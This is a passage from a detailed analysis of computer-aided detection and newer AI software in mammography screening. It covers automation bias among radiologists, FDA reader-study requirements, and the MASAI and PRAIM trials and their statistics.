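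This comparison does not include readings without advice, so harder mammograms among the 12 could explain some of the gap, though they would have to be very hard to bring accuracy down to 20%. The task also differed from using CAD, because a radiologist can simply copy a suggested category, whereas a CAD mark only shows a location. Choosing the wrong category also matters little if the woman is recalled either way.

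In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a real commercial AI system. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without it and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

Automation bias may not explain all of this large drop. The readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, and specificity for this group rose from 21% to 39%. Readers who followed the marks would have recalled more of these women. The readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, or they may have been responding to the AI's scores, which ran from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's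 mammogram with three marks that scored between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her without the AI, but only two with it, perhaps because the scores were low.

Eye tracking gave some support to the idea that readers search less with AI. When they looked at cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Jessie Gommers, who led the study, saw this as a way to help radiologists prioritise, but it works well only when the cancer is in a flagged area.

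### Thousands of false marks for each extra cancer

A radiologist who is reassured when CAD leaves an area unmarked may still dismiss most of the marks she sees. Lehman and colleagues estimated that even if CAD helped radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, their most optimistic case, it would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each one. At that rate, an American radiologist who reads the minimum of 480 mammograms a year would find an extra cancer about once every two years. If the benefit were half as large, she would find one about every four years and see twice as many false marks in between.

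A radiologist using the software would soon learn that its marks are nearly always wrong. She would have little chance to learn otherwise, because nothing happens when she dismisses a false mark, and if she dismisses a correct one, she may hear about it a year or more later, or never. The software also marks cancers she has already noticed, which may give her some confidence in it but no reason to follow a mark she disagrees with.

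The radiologist also has to dismiss nearly all the marks to keep false alarms down. Suppose the software makes 3,000 false marks on 1,000 women's mammograms. If she acted on 5% of them, she could recall up to 150 more women to find one cancer. To keep the extra recalls to ten, about the number in the 2011 registry study, she would have to dismiss 99.7% of the false marks. She could do this and still act on the correct mark only if it looked clearly different from the others. But the correct mark is on a spot she has just overlooked or judged harmless.

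The British readers in Gilbert's study practised for two months on training sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would learn to dismiss marks when cancer was rare. They then cleared 93% of the healthy women whose mammograms had marks, but also 18% of the women whose cancers the software had marked correctly.

In that study, a larger mark meant the software rated cancer as more likely. Readers recalled 94% of the cancers with a large mark for a mass and 71% of those with a small one. The cancers with large marks were probably more obvious anyway, but showing the software's confidence might help readers decide which marks to examine again.

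### Weak software, ignored marks or misplaced trust

After the 2011 registry study, Radiology Today wrote that "a tool is only as good as the people who use it", but left open whether the technology or its users were to blame for CAD's poor results. The experiments partly answer that question.

The software helped readers so little partly because it failed to mark many of the cancers they missed. ImageChecker marked only 27% of the hardest cancers in Taylor's experiment, which limited how much it could help. But it had marked 42% of the cancers that readers missed, and the readers gained almost nothing from those marks. Its false marks probably did more damage than its missed cancers, because they gave readers a good reason to ignore the correct marks.

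There is good evidence that radiologists ignored many correct marks. In Florence, they acted on at most a third of the correct marks on cancers they had missed before. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that CAD reduced radiologists' errors, but that radiologists still ignored more than two thirds of the prompts. They presumably meant correct prompts, since a radiologist who acted on nearly a third of all marks would recall most of her patients.

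Ignored marks explain why radiologists found few extra cancers, but not why they found fewer of the unmarked ones, because a radiologist who ignored the software would perform the same with or without it. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammography that found no effect of CAD and concluded that the marks did not influence radiologists overall. Povyakalo and colleagues warned against this inference, because gains on some cancers and losses on others can cancel out.

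In all four experiments with CAD, radiologists missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than they did when reading without it, which suggests that they trusted it too much when it marked nothing. Each experiment has weaknesses, and it is less clear how much this misplaced trust mattered in clinics. Radiologists who were reassured by missing marks should have recalled fewer healthy women, but clinics that used CAD on film recalled more. Any such reassurance must have affected recalls less than false marks did. With digital mammograms, the extra recalls disappeared, and radiologists who read both with and without CAD seemed to find fewer cancers with it. That fits misplaced trust better, but the comparison had serious problems.

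The loss of sensitivity in ordinary screening may also have been small. Test sets contain many cancers that the software misses. If the software marks 80% of cancers in ordinary screening and radiologists respond as those in Taplin's study did, their sensitivity would fall by about one percentage point, too little for any of the registry studies to detect.

Radiologists most likely gained little from the software because it made so many false marks that they learned to dismiss the correct ones too. They probably also missed some cancers because they trusted the software when it marked nothing, though nobody has measured how many in ordinary screening. The same radiologist can easily make both mistakes, since if the software marks most healthy women's mammograms, she has reason to doubt its marks and to feel reassured when there are none.

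### Using the software as instructed

Supporters of CAD can reply that users are to blame for misplaced trust. If radiologists read the films first and used the marks only to add recalls, as instructed, *b* could not fall. Poor results from clinics that skipped the first reading would then be evidence against those clinics rather than against CAD.

Strigini and colleagues analysed this procedure as a safety system with two independent chances to notice a cancer, but doubted that it worked that way in practice. The equipment doesn't stop a radiologist from looking at the marks first, which is quicker. She may also not be aware of noticing a lesion and judging it as separate steps.

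The researchers in Taylor's experiment told readers to look at the films as usual before looking at the marks. Alberdi and colleagues gave the same instructions in 2004, but their readers still did badly on the unmarked cancers. For the 2005 study, observers also spent about a month watching readers use CAD in experiments and in everyday screening. They saw readers trying to work out why the software had marked a spot, and the study found some evidence that readers were using it in ways its developers had not intended.

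AI advice may mislead radiologists even when they read the images first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists manipulated AI advice. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 36.1% of cases. When it came after their own reading, they revised their opinion towards it in 33.9%. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both figures by about half.

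Fenton's 2007 answer to his critics applies here too, since a clinic deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how radiologists use it in practice. Lehman and colleagues also judged CAD by its results in community practice, although they allowed that proper training might improve those results. The defence is also hard to disprove, since CAD's supporters can blame any bad result on misuse unless the researchers recorded how each radiologist used the marks.

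It is more useful to the software's designers. A program could hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded her decision, and then let her add recalls but not withdraw them. That would stop her from dismissing a suspicious finding because the software had not marked it, but it would not prevent the careless first readings that worried Nishikawa.

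## Reader studies as the later route to approval

When the FDA approved the first CAD systems, nobody had measured how many more cancers radiologists found with them. Companies now usually measure this in a reader study, though it is not obvious how well a laboratory result carries over to a clinic.

### How the method works

Researchers first collect old mammograms from women whose outcome they know. A biopsy confirms the cancers, and for most of the healthy women a normal mammogram about a year later confirms that they did not have cancer. They then choose an enriched set of a few hundred cases, perhaps a quarter of them with cancer.

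Each radiologist reads every case twice, once with the software and once without. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guide for manufacturers, recommends at least four weeks between the two readings so that she forgets the images. She reads half the cases with the software in the first session and the other half with it in the second. If she is more tired or more practised in one session, this affects both conditions equally and cancels out.

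For each case, a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman and rates how suspicious the images look, often from 0 to 100. The researchers use the ratings to calculate each radiologist's AUC with and without the software, then average the difference over all the radiologists.

The hard part is the margin of error. Twenty radiologists reading 240 cases twice produce 9,600 readings, but these are far from 9,600 independent pieces of evidence. One unusual cancer that the software happens to show well can improve the readings of all 20 radiologists, and one radiologist who gets on well with the software can do better on dozens of cancers. A multi-reader, multi-case analysis allows for both. In simplified form, the variance of the average difference (the square of its standard error) is

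*r*/*R* + *c*/*C* + *e*/(*R* × *C*)

for *R* readers and *C* cases. Here *r* is how much the software's effect varies between readers, *c* is how much it varies between cases, and *e* is everything else, such as a reader's own inconsistency. Recruiting more readers shrinks the first and last terms but does nothing to the middle one, so even a thousand radiologists can't make up for too few cancers. An analysis that left out the first term would apply only to these particular radiologists, who may be unlike the ones who later use the software.

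### PowerLook Tomo Detection

In March 2017 the FDA approved iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection based on a study like this. The software works on tomosynthesis, a newer form of mammography in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer turns them into a stack of thin slices. Overlapping tissue hides less, but the radiologist has many more images to look through.

PowerLook searches the slices for masses and other soft-tissue abnormalities but does not detect calcifications. It blends up to five abnormalities from each stack into a flat summary picture, and the radiologist can jump from there to the slice that shows each one. Radiologists use it from the start of the reading, whereas they were supposed to look at the marks of early CAD only afterwards.

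According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017), iCAD collected 603 cases from two American centres and three abroad, and selected 240 for the study. Of these 240 women, 61 (25.4%) had cancer, about fifty times the share in ordinary screening. A further 57 had benign biopsies, 20 had been recalled and then cleared by further imaging, and 102 had normal mammograms. Twenty radiologists read all 240 cases with and without iCAD's software.

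iCAD set itself two goals. Reading had to be faster with the software, and accuracy had to be "non-inferior", which meant that the confidence interval had to rule out a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more. The study met both goals. Reading time fell by 29.2% (95% confidence interval 21.1% to 36.5%), or about 20 seconds per case (12.6 to 26.6). Over a thousand women, that would save a radiologist nearly five and a half hours.

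| | Without PowerLook | With PowerLook | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.841 | 0.850 | +0.009 (−0.012 to +0.030) |
| Cancerous lesions found | 82.3% | 84.5% | +2.1 points (−0.7 to +5.0) |
| Women with cancer recalled | 84.7% | 87.1% | +2.4 points |
| Women without cancer recalled | 47.4% | 49.2% | +1.8 points |

The improvement in accuracy was tiny and could have been due to chance. Pairing each of the 61 women with cancer with each of the 179 without gives 10,919 pairs, and the rise in AUC means that the average radiologist ranked about 100 more of these pairs correctly.

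A fall of 0.05 in AUC would have been serious. On the usual bell-curve model of ratings, a radiologist who clears 90% of healthy women finds about 55% of cancers with an AUC of 0.841, but about 45% with an AUC of 0.791. iCAD's result was much better than its margin required. Even a fall of 0.012, the lower end of the interval, would reduce the share of cancers found by only about three percentage points.

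The design is also efficient. The study included only 61 women with cancer but measured the change in sensitivity to within about three percentage points. Fenton's 2007 registry study included nearly ten times as many women with cancer, yet its margin of error was about seven points.

iCAD also ran a test without the 20 readers, and it gave a very different impression. One radiologist, who knew where the cancers were, judged whether a colleague would be able to detect each one on the summary picture. Of the 48 cancers with a soft-tissue abnormality, she or he considered 25 visible enough on the ordinary picture and 44 on PowerLook's version, a rise from 52% to 92%. Yet the 20 readers' sensitivity for the same 48 cancers rose only from 83.7% to 87.1%, presumably because they could find most of them in the slices anyway.

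### The FDA's reservations

The FDA had serious criticisms. iCAD had excluded 50 cases because the radiologist who checked the outcomes disagreed with the centre that supplied them, and these cases may well have been harder to judge than the rest. It also had no one-year follow-up for the women with benign biopsies. The FDA wrote that these problems would have prevented approval if iCAD had not done further analyses, which supported the original results.

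Another weakness was that iCAD tested speed and accuracy separately, with no penalty for reading a case quickly and getting it wrong. One radiologist could have saved time by searching less carefully while a colleague became more accurate, and the averages would still have met both goals. The radiologists also knew that iCAD was timing them and that the software was supposed to make them faster, so some of the 20 seconds may come from trying to be quick.

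The FDA recognised that radiologists might rely too much on the software when it highlighted nothing. It accepted this risk partly because "the radiologist is always making the final decision". That is weak protection, since experiments on automation bias show that software can distort the final decision. There was little sign of over-reliance in this study, though. Thirteen of the cancers showed only as calcifications, which PowerLook cannot detect, and sensitivity for these fell from 88.1% to 87.3%, a difference of about two readings in 260.

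### What the FDA now requires

The FDA first issued its guide to these studies in 2012, after public hearings in 2008 and 2009, and revised it in 2022. The guide is not binding and gives companies a choice of designs. They can run a field test in clinical conditions, such as a randomised trial, although the FDA accepts that this may be impractical when a disease is rare. They can run an enriched reader study, which the agency calls "a possible surrogate for a field test". Or they can run a stress test, which is a reader study with unusually difficult cases. If the software helps most with difficult cases, a stress test will exaggerate its benefit in ordinary practice.

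For software that radiologists consult after their own reading, the FDA also accepts sequential reading, in which radiologists read each case first without the software's marks and then with them. Like Nishikawa, the FDA is concerned that radiologists may do worse on the first reading. It suggests withholding the marks in a random share of cases and telling radiologists only after the first reading whether a case is one of these.

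The agency also discourages companies from testing a new version on old test cases, because developers can end up tuning the software to them. A company that does reuse cases should keep the images away from its developers and recruit new readers each time.

The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) sets the binding rules. Before this order, each mammography CAD system needed its own full approval, as PowerLook did. A company can now apply for clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets some special requirements. One of these is test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population".

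The same order lists standalone tests and side-by-side comparisons as acceptable kinds of performance testing, even though that wording seems to demand a reader study. A standalone test cannot show that readers improve, so the order probably means that one can be enough when a company updates a product that has already been through a reader study. The FDA describes this approach in separate guidance for software that examines the colon, lungs and chest. A company may not need a new reader study if the new version's marks fall in much the same places as before, and if it either finds more abnormalities without making more false marks or makes fewer false marks without finding fewer abnormalities.

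It is less obvious how the 2020 wording applies to a product that only saves time. The order requires the assessment to use measures of diagnostic accuracy, and PowerLook's study did not prove that accuracy improved.

One commenter wanted the FDA to require data from clinics after a product went on sale. The agency refused, replying that in nearly 20 years of experience with these devices it had seen no signals that such studies were necessary. It had also received no medical device reports about the devices in the ten years before it proposed the change in 2018.

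This is a poor argument. Radiologists rarely find out that a mark they dismissed was correct, or that a missing mark wrongly reassured them, so they have little to report. The three registry studies, which had all appeared by 2018, were surely some kind of signal.

The FDA has been firmer about testing before sale. In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai petitioned it to exempt some radiology AI, including mammography CAD, from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency rejected the petition on April 1, 2026.

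Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives some of the reasons. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one product category, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies made these mistakes even though they already had another authorised product. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if the software became less accurate. In screening, a doctor often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy.

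### How well the laboratory predicts the clinic

Even without the software, the PowerLook readers would have recalled nearly half of the women without cancer, far more than radiologists recall in practice. One reason is the choice of cases, since other radiologists had already recalled or ordered a biopsy for 77 of the 179 women without cancer. The readers also had no earlier mammograms or patient history. The study setting may also have affected how they read the mammograms. The FDA warns that readers can change their habits when they realise a test set contains many cancers, or when they know their decisions will not affect anyone's care.

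David Gur, who led the Pittsburgh study of CAD, tested this directly. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists judged an enriched set of mammograms, including some they had read in the clinic. The researchers compared the radiologists' new recall decisions with the original clinical ones. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and had differed less from one another there (P < 0.01).

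Some of this could arise because researchers know about many cancers only from a radiologist's decision to recall the woman, so a set of confirmed cancers may favour the original reading. Still, a radiologist's score on a test set is not a safe estimate of her score in practice.

Other evidence is more favourable. Researchers in Sydney built a separate test set for each of ten readers from 200 examinations, and compared the readers' verdicts in the clinic with those they gave under three sets of test conditions. The news report *Test set mammography data can reasonably describe actual clinical reporting* gives their conclusion in its title. There is little research on the most obvious difference between test sets and the clinic, the proportion of cancers. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, searched the literature up to March 2010 and found only three studies that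 had tested how the share of diseased patients affects readers.

A company can reply that a reader study doesn't need realistic scores, because it compares two readings under the same artificial conditions. If laboratory conditions make radiologists 5% worse both with and without the software, the software's measured effect will still be about right.

That fails if the laboratory changes how radiologists respond to the software. Suppose a CAD system marks 80% of cancers and makes three false marks per woman. In a test set of 240 women, 60 of them with cancer, about one mark in 16 is correct. Among a thousand women in ordinary screening, 5 of them with cancer, about one mark in 750 is correct. A radiologist therefore has much more reason to take a mark seriously in the test, and a few reading sessions would not teach her to ignore marks, as a year in the clinic might. If she also misses more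 cancers in the laboratory, as Gur's results suggest, the software has more chances to help her. Both effects would make the software look better than it is.

### A reader study that agreed with practice

In *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014) tested CAD on images from a large trial of digital mammography. They used only cases in which a biopsy or a year of follow-up had established whether the woman had cancer. Radiologists read each case without CAD and then with it.

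*CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) reports that CAD had no significant effect on the radiologists' performance and did not change their diagnostic decisions. Yet Cole and colleagues noted that there was "room for improvement" in the radiologists' unaided readings, and the two CAD systems in the study detected most of the cancers on their own, with standalone sensitivities of 75% and 73%.

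A year later, Lehman and colleagues' study of American clinics also found no large benefit. Unlike Cole's study, it compared different women and clinics, while Cole's radiologists knew they were in an experiment. These weaknesses are unrelated, so they are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit in both studies.

Taylor's British experiment had found a similar result by 2005, when CAD was still spreading through American clinics. So a well-run reader study could have given an early warning of the disappointing results in practice, unlike the estimates that the FDA had accepted in 1998 and 2002.

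A product with a result like Cole's could still reach the market, because a finding of no significant change in accuracy can satisfy a non-inferiority test if the confidence interval is narrow enough. If CAD had also saved the radiologists time, it might have met both of iCAD's goals for PowerLook.

### What a reader study can establish

A reader study can show whether radiologists make better decisions with the software under test conditions, which is much better than guessing how they would respond to its marks. A negative result is probably more convincing than a positive one. If software does not help radiologists when cancers are common and its marks are often right, it is hard to see why it would help when cancers are rare and nearly all the marks are wrong. There could be exceptions, such as a program that is most useful to a tired radiologist at the end of a long day, and few laboratory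 studies would reveal that.

A positive result is harder to translate into practice, even if radiologists behave the same way there. With PowerLook, the average reader found 1.5 more of the 61 cancers and raised about three more false alarms among the other 179 women, or roughly two false alarms for each extra cancer, though both changes were small enough to be due to chance. If the same percentages held for a thousand women in ordinary screening, readers would find 0.12 more cancers and raise 18 more false alarms, or about 150 for each extra cancer. There would probably be fewer false alarms than that in a clinic, where most healthy women have nothing suspicious on their mammograms. A hospital could not work out the true ratio from the reader study, so someone would have to count recalls and cancers, including interval cancers, in real screening.

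## Trials and large studies of newer AI systems, 2021 to 2026

Swedish researchers have tested a newer kind of software in real screening and counted recalls, detected cancers and interval cancers. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. None of the main studies of early CAD had combined random assignment, ordinary screening and a full count of interval cancers.

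The software, Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, uses deep learning, in which a program learns what cancer looks like from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, its developers used more than 200,000 examinations, with more than 10,000 cancers. The examples included earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

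### How a score decided who read each mammogram

Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The table covers the 39,996 women in the AI group whom Lång and colleagues included in their first report. (The software failed to score 306 of them, who got the usual reading.)

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
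|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | no | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 1 | yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | yes | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists saw the score before they opened the images, but switched on the software's marks only at the end of their reading. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

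In the first report, radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women with this flag, and 136 of those 189 (72%) had cancer. That rate is high enough that the radiologists may have been too reluctant to recall women, and some of the 301 they did not recall may also have had cancer.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and write that the design was meant "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms among women with low scores if they know that cancer is very rare in that group, and miss fewer cancers among women with a score of 10 if they know that about one in 14 of them has cancer.

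The researchers saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate was the same in both groups. But that rate doesn't show whether low scores falsely reassured radiologists. If a low score led a radiologist to dismiss a cancer, it would turn up later as an interval cancer. This could have happened, because in earlier studies of the same version of the software, fewer than half of interval cancers had scored 10.

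Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept the better readers from being concentrated in one group, a problem in the American comparisons of radiologists with and without CAD. The radiologists necessarily knew which group they were reading.

### Eleven fewer interval cancers

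*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what radiologists found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
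| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms. The trial's main outcome, the interval cancer rate, was 12% lower in the AI group.

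MASAI, like iCAD's test of PowerLook, was a non-inferiority trial. Its margin was 20% more interval cancers than with two readers, or about one more for every 2,800 women at the control group's rate. Lång and colleagues chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading saved. Someone who cared less about radiologists' workload could reasonably have chosen a smaller margin.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below the trial's limit of 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI was no worse. By the usual formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end to 1.21. With so few interval cancers, the trial could meet its goal only if the AI group had a lower rate than the control group. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers,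 the upper end would have been about 1.33.

The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference was 11 cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to 26 in groups of this size. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

Many reports missed this distinction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez also treats the reduction as established. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction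 nonsignificant.

### Which cancers were the extra ones?

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers was not. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity rose from 60% to 71.1% even among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see.

The higher sensitivity with AI is weaker evidence of a benefit than it appears. Sensitivity was 80.5% (338/420) with AI and 73.8% (262/355) without, but finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if none of the extra cancers would have become interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not come from having fewer interval cancers.

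Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. But by the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of the gap may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would not have been found until the next screen without AI, or that would never have caused harm.

The table divides the cancers counted in the two reports into three groups: non-luminal A invasive cancers, which tend to be more aggressive; other invasive cancers; and in situ cancers, most of which are DCIS.

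| | With AI: screening + interval | Without AI: screening + interval |
|---|---|---|
| More aggressive invasive cancers | 98 + 43 = 141 | 77 + 59 = 136 |
| Other invasive cancers | 172 + 32 = 204 | 140 + 30 = 170 |
| In situ cancers | 68 + 7 = 75 | 45 + 4 = 49 |

The first row shows the most encouraging result in the trial. The total number of aggressive cancers was almost the same in both groups, but radiologists using AI found more of them at screening, and fewer appeared later (43, compared with 59 without AI). That drop could be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues reported it only descriptively.

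In the other two rows, radiologists found more cancers at screening, but interval cancers did not fall. Some of the women with these extra cancers will have been diagnosed earlier, and others may have had treatment they never needed. Unnecessary treatment is less of a worry for the in situ cancers, because none of the increase in DCIS was low-grade, the kind least likely to become invasive. The next round of screening should help show whether AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group.

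### What MASAI cannot separate

MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show which part of the AI-supported one changed the results. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to spots they would have overlooked. The scores may have made them more careful with the riskiest mammograms, and the instruction about the top 1% may have made them readier to recall. Perhaps they were also less tired, with half as much to read. Dropping the second reader for low scores presumably meant that a few cancers were missed, but the gains elsewhere would hide that loss. Separating these effects would require more trial groups, such as one in which radiologists saw the scores but not the marks.

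The result also depends on the 16 radiologists, most of whom read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. The published confidence intervals account for chance variation in which women had cancer, but not for the possibility that another group of radiologists might respond differently to the software.

Their response may even have changed during the trial. The first report, on 80,000 women, found 20% more cancers with AI. Subtracting its counts from the final ones leaves about 94 cancers with AI and 59 without it among the last 26,000 women, or over 50% more with AI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the software and perhaps trusting it more. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference between the two periods. Growing trust could also lead radiologists to rely on the software too much, a risk that Lång and colleagues acknowledged.

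Lång and colleagues estimated that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women. They assumed a rate of 50 readings an hour and did not measure the time saved. The true figure is probably lower, since most of the readings that AI made unnecessary were of low-risk mammograms, which are quicker to read.

### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use AI

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it did not assign women to groups at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and each could choose whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara. If at least one did, the mammogram counted in the AI group.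 Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they started reading. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. It displayed an alert and the suspicious area only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious, so that she could reconsider.

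Radiologists saw this alert on 2,233 mammograms and accepted it on about half. Of these women, 204 turned out to have cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. In Freer and Ulissey's study of early CAD, about one mark in 4,500 led to an extra cancer being found. An alert shows only that one reader had passed the mammogram as normal, and the other might still have caught the cancer, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed.

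Radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). These estimates come from a statistical model. The actual rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it.

The model was needed because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their old viewer for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially could not enlarge all four images together, and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss with colleagues who had used the same viewer. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had more cancers to find, which made AI look worse than it was.

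Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and changed their planned analysis. For each mammogram, they estimated the chance that it would be read with AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had the normal tag. They used overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

If a pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 mammograms tagged normal, each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so both sets add up to 9. If a pair always used AI, their mammograms would get no weight, because the pair read none without AI for comparison.

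The correction matters more for recalls than for cancers. The middle row of the table shows a simpler calculation from the published counts. It adjusts for the normal tag but not for differences between radiologists.

| Per 1,000 women | Cancers found, with and without AI | Recalls, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 6.4, 6.0 | 44.5, 38.4 |
| Allowing for the tag only | 6.9, 5.6 | 46.6, 36.4 |
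| Allowing for the tag and the radiologists | 6.7, 5.7 | 37.4, 38.3 |

Radiologists found more cancers with AI in all three rows, but only the last row shows no increase in recalls with AI. Radiologists who recall many women must have used AI more often than their colleagues did. That is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the result on recalls depend heavily on the model.

The correction may also be incomplete, because it treated all mammograms without the normal tag alike, although some were far more suspicious than others. Of the mammograms without the tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. In MASAI, more than a quarter of the women in a similar top group had cancer. At that rate, this small gap could account for about a third of the difference in the table's middle row. Adjusting for the radiologists may or may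 not have removed this imbalance.

Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test does not rule out a moderate bias.

More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were DCIS. Radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. They also found more invasive cancers with AI, 5.2 per 1,000 instead of 4.8, but that difference could be due to chance. This looks uncomfortably like the pattern with early CAD. Eisemann and colleagues had no data on interval cancers yet, so PRAIM can't show whether the extra detection prevented any. They still called for "urgent efforts" to put AI into screening guidelines, which seems premature on this evidence alone. MASAI is stronger evidence for doing so, because it assigned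 women at random and most of the extra cancers it found were invasive.

### Software as the second reader

AI can also replace one of the two readers outright. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared several reading procedures on the same mammograms, much as CADET II did. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

In that arrangement, the software assesses each mammogram independently, and radiologists discuss any case it flags. The radiologist does her first reading without seeing the software's result, so the result can't make that reading careless or falsely reassure her. Early CAD made far too many false marks to be used this way.

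*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system, working on its own, with radiologists' past decisions on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include many cancers found at the next screen.

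In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by 17.7%. That figure is an estimate of joint performance from old mammograms, like the estimates that supported the first CAD approvals. However, the software's verdicts are real, and only the outcome of the discussion that follows is a guess.

The researchers also ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the software flags a mammogram as suspicious. A hospital that installed the system with the original threshold could have had very different results from the study's.

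The British trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is testing whether software can replace the second reader. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, November 2026) describes it as enrolling 700,000 women at 30 screening sites. If the researchers count interval cancers, a trial of that size could measure a difference in their rate at least two and a half times as precisely as MASAI did, and so could show whether a reduction like MASAI's 12% is real.

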